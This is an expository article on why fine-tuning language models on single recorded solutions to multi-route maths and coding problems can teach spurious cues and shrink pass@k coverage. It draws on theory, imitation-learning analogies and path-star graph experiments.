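# Fine-tuning on problems with several valid solution routes: arbitrary choices, spurious cues and loss of output diversity

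## Branch points in solution traces and how variety is measured

Large language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems partly by imitating worked solutions. Many of these problems have several correct solutions, but a training set usually contains only one per problem, with no explanation of why its author chose that approach. Models fine-tuned on such data often become more accurate on a single attempt, but their repeated attempts grow more alike, sometimes so alike that a large batch of attempts solves fewer problems than it did earlier in training. One explanation attributes this loss to the unexplained choices in the data.

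Take a school problem. A farm has 20 animals, all of them chickens or rabbits, with 56 legs in total. How many are rabbits? One solution uses algebra in words: call the number of rabbits r, so that there are 20 − r chickens; the legs come to 4r + 2(20 − r) = 56, which simplifies to 2r = 16, so there are 8 rabbits. Another solution is a short Python program:

```
for r in range(21):
    if 4*r + 2*(20 - r) == 56:
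        print(r)
```

The program tries every possible number of rabbits and prints 8. Both this and the algebraic solution are correct, but neither includes a reason for choosing its method, and nothing in the problem favours one over the other.

A solution trace is the written reasoning that leads from a problem to its answer, and a route is one way of solving the problem, however it is worded. A branch point is a place in a trace where more than one continuation is reasonable. Here it comes at the first word. Neither trace includes the selection reason, which is the author's reason for taking one route over another.

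### How a model learns from traces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and the result is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues with the same objective on chosen example responses. For a problem x and a recorded response y, made up of a trace and a final answer, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, averaged over the training examples, as

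L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x)

where π(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x) is the probability that the model gives to token t of the recorded response, given the problem and the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss by raising those probabilities. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes the aim as aligning the model's output distribution with that of the data. The formula gives no credit for other correct answers. If the recorded trace opens with "Call", then probability on "for", which would have started the program, costs as much as probability on gibberish.

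Training usually makes several full passes, called epochs, through the same examples. The traces often come from a stronger model, called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which often follows SFT, uses the model's own attempts instead. The model writes several solutions, an automatic checker tests each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

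A trained model writes a solution by sampling one token after another. The sampling temperature T controls how strongly it favors the most likely tokens. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a token that starts the algebra and 0.1 to one that starts the program. At T = 0.5 the split becomes roughly 0.99 to 0.01, and at T = 2 it becomes 0.75 to 0.25. How varied a model's attempts look therefore depends on temperature as well as training.

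### The fork-in-the-road hypothesis

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) define a fork-in-the-road pattern as a decision point with several viable continuations where the preceding text lacks "sufficient information for models to learn to uniquely determine a single path". A fork can be small, such as which algebraic step to take next, or large, such as whether to reason in words or write a program.

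Their hypothesis is that a model trained on many such forks cannot learn a rule for choosing that carries over to new problems, because the data contain none. It may instead pick up spurious cues, which are features that go along with the chosen route in the training data but have no bearing on which route works. If the few training problems about animals happened to have program solutions, the model could learn to write code when it sees the word "legs". The model then puts most of its probability on a subset of the routes, so its repeated attempts resemble one another and problems that a neglected route would have solved stay unsolved. Nguyen and colleagues test this on synthetic graph problems and on mixed sets of maths solutions.

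The hypothesis combines several claims, and some can be true without the others. A model could follow a spurious cue with complete confidence and still solve as many problems, provided it carries out either route equally well. It could also lose variety without following any cue, by coming to favour the same route on every problem. A drop in the number of problems solved is therefore not, on its own, evidence for the claim about cues.

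### Free choice, hidden search and outside selection

The definition covers at least three situations, and a well-trained model should behave differently in each.

In a free choice, every available route leads to the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 2019 American school competition, where the task is to count the 8-cube towers a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, with one cube left over. One route splits the count by the colour of the leftover cube and adds 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. The other uses the fact that each 8-cube tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all 9 cubes, since the leftover cube can only go on top, and computes 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. An ideal learner keeps both routes available. If it is equally good at both, the exact proportions matter little, but if it tends to slip on one, it should favour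 the other. Which route it should favour depends on its own skills, so a trace by another author can't show this.

In hidden search, by contrast, only some routes work and the prompt determines which, but the trace omits the search for a working route. One synthetic problem from Nguyen and colleagues sets n = 10 and builds two chains of variables on it. In the first chain, m = n + 12, k = m + 3 and h = k + 4. In the second, l = n + 19, j = l + 17 and x = j + 2. The task is to find x. Both m and l follow from n, but only l leads to x. Anyone who works backwards from x to j to l can see this before doing any arithmetic, but a forward trace just starts with l = 29 and continues to x = 48. The prompt does contain enough information to pick the only viable branch. The case fits the definition only because of the words "for models to learn", since the data don't demonstrate how to extract that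 information.

Written solutions in human mathematics often omit the exploration that preceded them. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line rotates around one point of a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot. The task is to find a starting position from which every point serves as pivot infinitely often. The written solution takes a few sentences and begins by choosing a line that divides the points roughly in half, a step whose use becomes clear only later. According to the paper, most contestants would have tried other tools, such as convex hulls, without success, but the written solution includes none of that exploration.

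Here an ideal learner does the search and then puts all its probability on the branch that works. The worst outcome is high confidence in the wrong branch, so a learner that cannot do the search should at least stay uncertain. If it splits its probability evenly between two branches, ten attempts will almost always include the right one.

The third situation is outside selection, where something that isn't in the prompt determined the choice. Nguyen and colleagues built one training set by combining solutions in words from one public dataset with Python solutions from another, so whether a problem is paired with a program depends only on which dataset it came from. They suggest that annotators' preferences and data curation often determine the choice in practice.

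If the prompt doesn't label a trace's source, an ideal learner should treat the source as unknown. When half the traces are programs and source is unrelated to subject, it should give each route about half its probability on every problem. If the prompt does label the source, the learner should use the label. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) describes similar behavior in models trained on action sequences, where a token sometimes marked the type of agent that produced the data. The models used the token to make better predictions when it was present. Without it, they defaulted to the most common strategy, and their performance rose in proportion to the share of the data that came from an expert.

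Two sources rarely cover the same problems. If the dataset of programs has more questions about percentages than the other dataset, the word "percent" predicts a program in the combined data, and a learner that minimises the SFT loss should use that cue. The cue is still spurious, because it has no bearing on which route works. So for outside selection, perfect imitation and good problem solving can require different behaviour.

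A training set can have across-problem variety, with one route per problem but different routes on different problems, or within-problem variety, with several routes for the same problem. Half the solutions can be in words and half in programs under either arrangement, but only within-problem variety gives direct evidence that the problem doesn't determine the route. The three situations also overlap in real data. For example, the choice between algebra and code in the rabbit problem is free, but a dataset's origin may have settled it. Writing out the missing reasoning would help with hidden search, but not where the route was chosen because of the dataset's name, since there is no reasoning to write out.

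### Pass@k, and why accuracy can hide a loss

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work on program synthesis and gave the estimator now in general use. For each problem, generate n attempts, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

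pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain only failures. The score for a whole test set is the average over its problems.

Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k = 5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible batches, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. Computing 1 − 0.8⁵ from the observed success rate of 0.2 gives 0.672, but Chen and colleagues show that this simpler method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. For their own measurements, with k up to 100, they drew 200 attempts per problem.

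Coverage is the share of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts, or pass@k at large k. It can be far higher than single-attempt accuracy. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), one model fixed 15.9% of the issues in a software benchmark with a single attempt and 56% with 250. Coverage shrinkage is a fall in pass@k at large k during training, often while pass@1 rises.

Pass@1 cannot show such a fall, because it averages over problems. A model that succeeds half the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With ten attempts per problem, the first model's pass@10 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999, while the second's is still 0.5.

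A model can even have a much lower pass@1 than another model but a higher pass@k when k is large. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, for a pass@1 of 53%, and the other with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, for a pass@1 of 13%. At k = 20, the second model's pass@k is 0.84 and the first's is 0.67, because the first still has only about a 2% chance of solving its hardest problem.

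Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, turn this into an inequality. If m is the average pass@1 and v is the variance of the success probability across problems, then for k of 2 or more

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((1 − m)² + v)^(k/2)

At equal accuracy, more variance means a lower upper bound. For the model that solves every problem half the time, v is 0 and the bound at k = 10 equals the true value, 0.999. For the model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, v is 0.25 and the bound is 0.969, well above the true value of 0.5. The bound therefore moves in the right direction but can badly understate the size of the loss. The histogram of success probabilities is more informative. Dang and colleagues found that these probabilities increasingly concentrated near 0 and 1 as they fine-tuned a small model on grade-school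 maths.

A difference in pass@k between models measured at one temperature may partly reflect the choice of temperature, because the best temperature can vary with k. For one model that Chen and colleagues evaluated, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### Variety of wording, of meaning and of route

Coverage counts solved problems, whereas output diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. Researchers measure at least three kinds of diversity. They measure diversity of wording by comparing short runs of words. They usually measure diversity of meaning by using a separate model to convert each response into a vector, called an embedding, and then measuring the distances between vectors. To measure diversity of route, they need people or another language model to judge how each solution works.

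Outputs can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training after pretraining. On a story-writing task, the score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the version trained on reasoning traces, while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and scored only the final answers, so the scores are not direct evidence about variety in solution routes.

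Neither score measures route well. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked annotators whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach and compared the labels with standard measures. A light rewrite, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, could make two solutions with the same approach score as further apart than two with different approaches. The measures also scored solutions with different approaches as similar, because correct solutions to a problem share so much setup and notation. In larger tests, existing measures usually distinguished sets with one approach from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

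Judging routes directly is also difficult, because it requires deciding what counts as a different route. Yang and colleagues classify solutions by the decisive step that gives the argument its structure. GPT-5.4 solved the tower problem by counting all 6,561 colourings of 8 cubes and subtracting those with too many of some colour. Yang and colleagues coded this as the same strategy as splitting by leftover cube, though many mathematicians would call it a third route. The judge in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) is instructed to make finer distinctions, and also to count two solutions as different if they share a general approach but diverge in crucial intermediate steps. Even with a single definition, the annotators in Lee and colleagues agreed on only 80% of pairs. Route counts from different papers are therefore not comparable, though a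 change measured with one fixed judge is still informative.

Route variety and coverage can also change independently. When Lee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a common RLVR method, pass@32 on olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. They call the second measure coverage too, but it counts approaches rather than solved problems. The two figures come from different problems, because the approach count requires problems that the model already solves many times. A model can solve more problems by executing one route more reliably, and an extra route adds nothing to coverage if the model can't carry it out or already solves the problem without it.

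A model can also be highly accurate while producing only a narrow range of strategies. Yang and colleagues tested four models, all at the frontier in spring 2026, on 80 competition problems, and each solved 95% to 100% of them. When asked for several strategies per problem, each model recovered between 46% and 69% of the 217 strategies that coders had found in an online community's solutions. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it sets one response against the pooled work of many people. Together, the four models recovered 81%.

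Wrong answers also add variety, so some loss of diversity comes from models making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues isolated this effect by remeasuring diversity of meaning among correct responses only. Less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming benchmark, compared with 57% to 64% on the maths benchmarks.

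## What training on one recorded route teaches, in theory

Under the SFT loss, any probability on a correct but unrecorded route counts as waste, so it can seem that training must push a model towards a single route. That doesn't follow. Take one branch point with two continuations, A and B, and suppose that the recorded traces take A with probability q on every problem, whatever the problem is about. If the model gives A probability p, its average loss at that point is

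L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. With an even split (q = 0.5), p = 0.5 gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Raising p to 0.99 increases the loss to 2.308, because the model then assigns only 1% probability to a route that appears in half the traces.

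So training with cross-entropy on balanced data doesn't push a model to take the same route on every problem. (By contrast, Dang and colleagues prove that two simple reinforcement learning methods can collapse onto one of several equally good options.) But the calculation assumes that no feature of a problem predicts its recorded route, and in a finite training set some feature almost always does.

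### One thousand problems with one trace each

Suppose a training set has 1,000 problems with one trace each, 500 solved by route A and 500 by route B. Nothing in any problem gives a reason to prefer either route. A model that assigns each route a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 per choice. Now suppose some feature of the text appears in every A problem and no B problem. A model that uses this feature to assign a probability of 0.99 to the recorded route has a loss of −ln 0.99 = 0.010, and the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1.

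The feature can be meaningless, and it can be a weighted sum of hundreds of small details. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, cites a classical threshold for when such a sum can separate two groups of examples, which is that the number of features must be more than half the number of examples. If coin tosses decided the routes of 1,000 problems, 500 features would give an even chance that some weighted sum separates the problems by route, and 550 would make it nearly certain. Even small language models represent a text with several hundred numbers, and fine-tuning usually changes how they compute those numbers, so a separating rule is very likely to be available.

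The same paper groups the training data by context, meaning all the text before a given token, and counts which tokens follow each context. The loss can't fall below the entropy of those counts, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. This minimum is zero if every context has only one recorded next token, and ln 2 if every context has two equally common ones.

When the training set records both routes for every problem, a model that gives route A probability p has a total loss of −ln p − ln(1 − p) = −ln[p(1 − p)] on the two recorded choices. The product p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so the total loss is at least ln 4, or ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per choice. No function of the problem can give a lower loss, and favouring either route on any problem raises it. A spurious cue therefore gives no advantage here, though it still does when each problem has only one recorded route and the routes are split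 50–50 across problems.

This protection has two limits. First, it applies only where the text before the branch is identical. At the first word of a solution, the context is just the problem, so both continuations count. Ten lines in, the preceding text differs between the two traces, so each later branch point again has a single recorded continuation. Second, it covers only recorded routes. In Thrampoulidis's linear model, training by gradient descent matches the odds among recorded tokens to their frequencies but drives the probability of every unrecorded token towards zero. A valid third route that appears in neither trace would lose probability along with nonsense.

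### What a wrong commitment costs on new problems

In an idealised example, only route A works on 20% of test problems, only route B works on another 20%, and both work on the remaining 60%. The example assumes that the model can't tell which route works, that it always solves the problem when it takes a working route, that its attempts are independent, and that any cue it follows is unrelated to which route works.

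A model that picks each route half the time always succeeds on the 60% and succeeds half the time on the other 40%, so its pass@1 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A model that commits to one arbitrary route per problem also has a pass@1 of 0.8, because that route is right on half of the 40%. With eight attempts, the first model reaches 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁸) ≈ 0.998, while the second stays at 0.8 because all eight of its attempts take the same route.

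Most models would fall between these extremes. The table shows what happens as a model puts more probability on the route its cue favours. The losses are calculated for a cue that matches the recorded route on every training problem and on half of new problems.

| Probability on the cued route | Training loss per choice | Loss per choice on new problems | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
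| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.8 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 2.308 | 0.8 | 0.815 | 0.895 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Neither pass@1 nor the training loss shows the damage, which depends heavily on how confident the model is. At a confidence of 0.9, sampling more attempts recovers almost everything the model has lost, but at 0.99, even 64 attempts recover less than half of it.

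The gap shrinks but doesn't disappear without the assumption of flawless execution. If a working route succeeds half the time, both models have a pass@1 of 0.4, and pass@8 is about 0.958 for the even mixture and 0.797 for the committed model. The assumption that the model can't identify which route works matters more. A model that could do so would score 1.0 at every k with flawless execution.

Even with that ability, a model would still benefit from using a cue during training. Suppose the training problems have the same 20–20–60 mix and the traces split evenly wherever both routes work. A model that identifies exactly which routes work can reach zero loss on 40% of the choices, but its loss on the other 60% is still ln 2. This leaves an average loss of 0.416 across all choices, which only a cue can remove.

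### Why confidence keeps growing

A model keeps changing during training even after it favours the recorded route on every training problem. Dang and colleagues explain why with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and gives route A the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the weights put every training problem's score on the correct side of zero, doubling them keeps every score on the correct side and moves every probability closer to 0 or 1. This lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

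The growth rate is easy to work out for a single feature, with weight w, that equals +1 on A problems and −1 on B problems. The model gives the recorded route probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), so the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ). When w is large, the slope of the loss is about −e⁻ʷ, so gradient descent with small steps increases w at a rate proportional to e⁻ʷ. This gives w ≈ ln t, where t is training time in suitable units. The odds in favour of the cued route are eʷ, so they grow roughly in proportion to t even though w grows slowly.

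Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove the general version in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. On any data that a linear rule can separate, the size of the weights grows like log t and the training loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. The direction of the weights converges much more slowly, to the separator with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

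Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier far past the usual stopping point. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The model made fewer mistakes but was more confident in the ones it made. They argue that the higher loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse. That is reasonable for a classifier that outputs its top class, because scaling up the weights never changes which class is on top. The argument doesn't apply to a language model that makes repeated attempts, because the probabilities determine how often later attempts will differ from the first.

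Dang and colleagues ran this comparison on a toy problem, training a linear classifier with 1,000 features on two overlapping clusters of points and sampling its answers instead of always taking the likelier one. The classifier's weights kept growing after it had separated the training points. Its success probabilities on 400 test points moved towards 0 and 1, and pass@k fell while pass@1 continued to improve. Each point in this experiment has one correct label, so confidence can grow without arbitrary choices in the data. Arbitrary choices add predictions for which no amount of confidence is justified. For large reasoning models, Dang and colleagues say only that something similar "likely arises".

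Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study a closer match to an arbitrary branch point in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. The features determine only the probability of each label, and the label is then drawn at random, but the model has enough features to fit every training label. They prove that gradient descent, if stopped at the right time, approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. If it runs to convergence, its probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount and its loss on new data is unbounded. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the loss and error rate on new data were both close to their best possible values at a well-chosen stopping time, and both got worse once the model fitted the training set perfectly.

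This suggests that the number of epochs matters as well as the data. But early stopping is hard to use as a fix. Wu and colleagues choose the stopping time using the true odds, which nobody has in practice. A fine-tuning run also has only one stopping time for everything in the trace. When the choice between two routes is arbitrary and the model already gives them equal probability, the ideal amount of training on that choice is none, but the same run has to teach the model to carry out the routes correctly.

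It is unclear how far this applies to SFT. The proofs concern linear models with fixed features and unlimited training time, while SFT changes the features, usually runs for a few epochs, and typically uses the Adam optimiser or a variant of it. When Soudry and colleagues tried Adam on a small dataset, it too reached zero training error, but with a different separator. The argument would also fail for a loss function that limits confidence.

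### Causal misidentification

An older account of spurious cues comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windshield and dashboard, and the other the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. De Haan and colleagues call it causal misidentification when a learner treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

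De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. The learner then either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never did as well. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings better than the learner without the previous action, but scored lower when it played. They also cite driving results from another group. A model given the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

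More recordings of the same driver may not help, because the light comes on with the brake in all of them. Learning whether the light causes the driver to brake or only accompanies braking requires an intervention, such as switching the light on artificially and asking the expert what to do, or letting candidate policies drive and comparing the results.

Some cues in solution traces behave in the same way. In the earlier example of two merged datasets, the word "percent" predicts that the solution will be a program in the training data, the held-out data and any further data from the same sources. A model that uses the word will have a lower held-out loss, as the better-informed learner did in Pong.

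The cue in the example of 1,000 problems, by contrast, exists by chance. Another 1,000 problems with fresh coin tosses would break it, and it raises the loss on held-out problems as soon as the model becomes confident. More data therefore helps against accidental cues, and held-out loss can expose them, but neither helps with cues that come from how someone assembled the data.

The counterpart of switching on the brake light is to hold the problem fixed and change the route, as within-problem variety does.

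The analogy also fails because a driving model's actions change its later inputs, while the text of a maths problem stays the same whichever route a model picks. A driving model that brakes only when the brake light is on will never start braking, because the light stays off until it brakes. A similar problem can arise later in a maths trace, though, because training always supplies the recorded earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing, while in use the model has to continue from its own steps.

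Another difference is that failing to brake for a pedestrian is always a failure, while following a spurious cue does harm only on problems where the other route is the one that works.

With outside selection, the expert's reason may also be missing from the prompt altogether. In the driving example, by contrast, the pedestrian who makes the driver brake is visible in the image, so a better learner could find the true cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert knows from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator can see. In its airline pricing example, the experts know about seasonal patterns that the data omit, but fluctuating operating costs are hidden from everyone who sets the margin. Most selection reasons are like the seasonal patterns, in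 that whoever made the selection knows them but the data omit them.

Shao and colleagues note that an imitator generally can't recover the expert's rule in such a setting without further assumptions. The best it can do is match the expert's average behaviour given what it can observe. For a choice between two routes, that average is the proportion q from the start of this derivation. Their method can do better because it assumes that the noise adds to a numerical action and fades after a known number of steps, but there is no obvious way to add noise to a choice between algebra and code. A problem solver can do without the expert's rule, though, as long as it finds a route that works.

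### Which rule a model will adopt

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study SFT on questions that may have many correct answers, where training shows only one and the model may give any of them. They find that maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the SFT loss, works well if whoever wrote the training answers chose among the correct ones by one of a limited number of rules. The error then shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules divided by the number of examples. Maximum likelihood can fail completely if only the standard of correctness is simple and the writer's choices can be arbitrary.

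Their example has two candidate standards for a correct answer. Under the first, only 0 is ever correct, while under the second, 0 and 1 are both always correct. If the first is true, every trace shows 0, which fits both standards. A model that maximises the likelihood can then answer 0 on every training question and 1 on every new question, because the likelihood determines only its answers to questions it has seen.

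A real network probably wouldn't behave this way, because its architecture and pretraining make some policies far easier to reach than others, whereas the example allows every policy that fits the data. But the example does show that the problem lies in the likelihood criterion rather than the traces, because Joshi and colleagues give another method that succeeds on the same data. The method keeps a weight for each candidate standard of correctness, discards any standard that rejects a recorded answer, and doubles the weight of any standard that accepts the recorded answer but would have rejected the learner's own. With 1,000 candidate standards, it makes at most nine mistakes.

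Sometimes the traces contain too little information for any method to learn the task. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from one recorded answer with learning from the full set of correct answers, or from a checker that judges the learner's own proposals. One of its examples has three possible answers. Either answer 1 is always correct, along with 2 or 3 depending on the question, or 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner with a checker can find out which case holds by asking about answer 1 once, and can then give the same correct answer to every question. If the traces never use answer 1, the learner can't tell from them which case holds, and no number of traces makes the task learnable.

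Even for tasks that are learnable from traces, Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of traces needed can grow as 1/εˡ, where ε is the tolerated error rate and l is the largest number of correct answers per question. With full sets of correct answers, the number of examples needed grows only as 1/ε. For three correct answers and an error rate of 1%, that means a million traces compared with a hundred full sets, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These are worst cases over all possible tasks, and they treat a whole solution as a single label. A pretrained model that can already solve a problem in several ways starts with much more information than the learner in these proofs.

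For the hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues, this establishes that a spurious rule is usually available and that following one lowers the training loss, but not which rule a large pretrained model will adopt. A model could memorise the route for each of the 1,000 problems and stay close to its original mixture of routes on new ones. It could also follow a simple cue, such as a single word, or a combination of details that no person would notice. All three can bring the training loss close to zero.

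Memorisation and a learned cue would have different effects on new problems, though. After pure memorisation, the model would take each route on a given problem about as often as it did before fine-tuning. With a cue that carries over, it would strongly favour one route on each problem, and that route would differ between problems, even if the two routes remained equally common overall. A model that took the same route on every problem would fit neither pattern, and with balanced data the SFT loss would penalise this. That collapse would need another cause, such as unbalanced data, a low sampling temperature or later reinforcement learning.

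## Experiments on graphs, puzzles and board games

In a synthetic task, a program can generate every problem and list every correct answer, so experimenters know whether each choice was free or forced. They can also count how often a fine-tuned model takes each branch on new problems. At an arbitrary branch point, the model would spread its probability across the branches if it had only memorised its training examples, and would favour one if it had learned a cue.

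### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a graph problem that looks trivial. Several separate paths lead out of a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one of the paths. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the edges are 5→3, 1→6, 5→1 and 3→8, the centre is 5 and the goal is 6, then the answer is 5, 1, 6. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal. Only one edge leads into 6, from 1, and only one leads into 1, from 5.

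Training uses teacher forcing, so when the model predicts 6 it has already received the recorded 5 and 1. It can find 6 without using the goal, by looking for the edge that starts at 1. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but stopped tapping when its coach gave an involuntary cue. The lookup predicts every node except the first one after the centre, because the centre has several outgoing edges. They call that first node the indecipherable token.

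They argue that the shortcut also makes the first node harder to learn. To find it without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to chain several backward lookups. Training on the later nodes of the path could have taught it those lookups, but those nodes stop providing useful feedback once the shortcut predicts them. The only feedback left is whether the first node was right, and a chain with one wrong link almost always ends at a wrong node. With c candidate operations for each of l links, the learner may have to search cˡ combinations, which is 100,000 for ten candidates and five links.

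The experiments used a fixed set of 200,000 training graphs and three models: a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three learned to reproduce the training paths. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths, no better than guessing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan forced a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, so they had learned to follow a path but not to find the one that leads to the goal. Writing the answers in reverse, from goal to centre, made the task learnable even for the model trained from scratch. Hiding the recorded steps during training forced the models to predict the whole path at once. This usually made the data too hard to fit, but on some of the easier graphs the models then learned the first node too.

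An accuracy of 1/d doesn't show how a model picks its path. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the failure as the model memorising the first node on training graphs, then picking randomly among the centre's neighbours on new ones. A model that guesses afresh on every attempt would score the same on a single attempt as one that commits to an arbitrary path per graph. Telling them apart requires repeated attempts on the same graph, and Bachmann and Nagarajan measured only single attempts.

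A similar failure can arise when many outputs are correct. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) discusses a task in which a model has to write two sibling nodes followed by their parent. The natural method is to pick the parent first, although it comes last in the text. According to the paper, a model trained on next-token prediction instead learns to predict the second sibling from the first, without learning to choose their parent in advance.

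### A dispute about the cause

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, tested whether the shortcut causes the failure. If it does, a model that only has to output the first node should do better, because it can't use the shortcut there. None of 11 training runs learned the task, for any number of paths from two to five.

This rules out the shortcut directly interfering with learning the first node. It doesn't refute the argument about lost feedback, since asking for the first node alone removes the same feedback by design. Bachmann and Nagarajan also ran this test, and clarified in correspondence with Frydenlund that they meant lost feedback. But the result doesn't explain why the goal isn't enough for the model to find the path.

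The format of the prompt was part of the answer. Frydenlund trained small transformers that read from left to right, as most language models do, and used teacher forcing in every run. The table gives the share of 11 runs that reached at least 95% accuracy.

| Order of edges | Position of question | Same graph repeated with another goal | 2 paths | 3 paths | 4 paths | 5 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
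| Fully shuffled | After graph | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully shuffled | Before graph | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each path kept together | After graph | No | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| Each path kept together | Before graph | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each path kept together | After graph | Yes | 100% | 91% | 91% | 36% |
| Fully shuffled | After graph | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So teacher forcing makes the first step unlearnable when combined with a prompt from which a left-to-right model struggles to reconstruct the paths, but not on its own. Frydenlund expects the problem to affect other tasks that require rebuilding a graph from shuffled edges, but doubts that it extends much further.

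The runs that repeated a graph with another goal are the most relevant to spurious cues. Frydenlund noticed that many failed runs were overfitting. So many graphs are possible that a training set of two million hardly ever contains the same one twice, and many combinations of node labels therefore happen to coincide with the right first step. These are accidental cues like those that separated the 1,000 problems by route in the theoretical example. Repeating a graph with a different goal makes these cues unreliable, because the correct first step changes while the graph stays the same. In the fully shuffled setting with three or more paths, this stopped the overfitting, but the model still didn't learn the search needed to solve the task.

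Frydenlund also proved that some left-to-right transformer can represent a solution to the original task, so the difficulty lies in learning it. Models that read the graph in both directions and then wrote the path from left to right learned the task with teacher forcing in up to 5 of 11 runs when trained on each graph with more than one goal. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) still describes it as an open question whether left-to-right models can learn the task this way.

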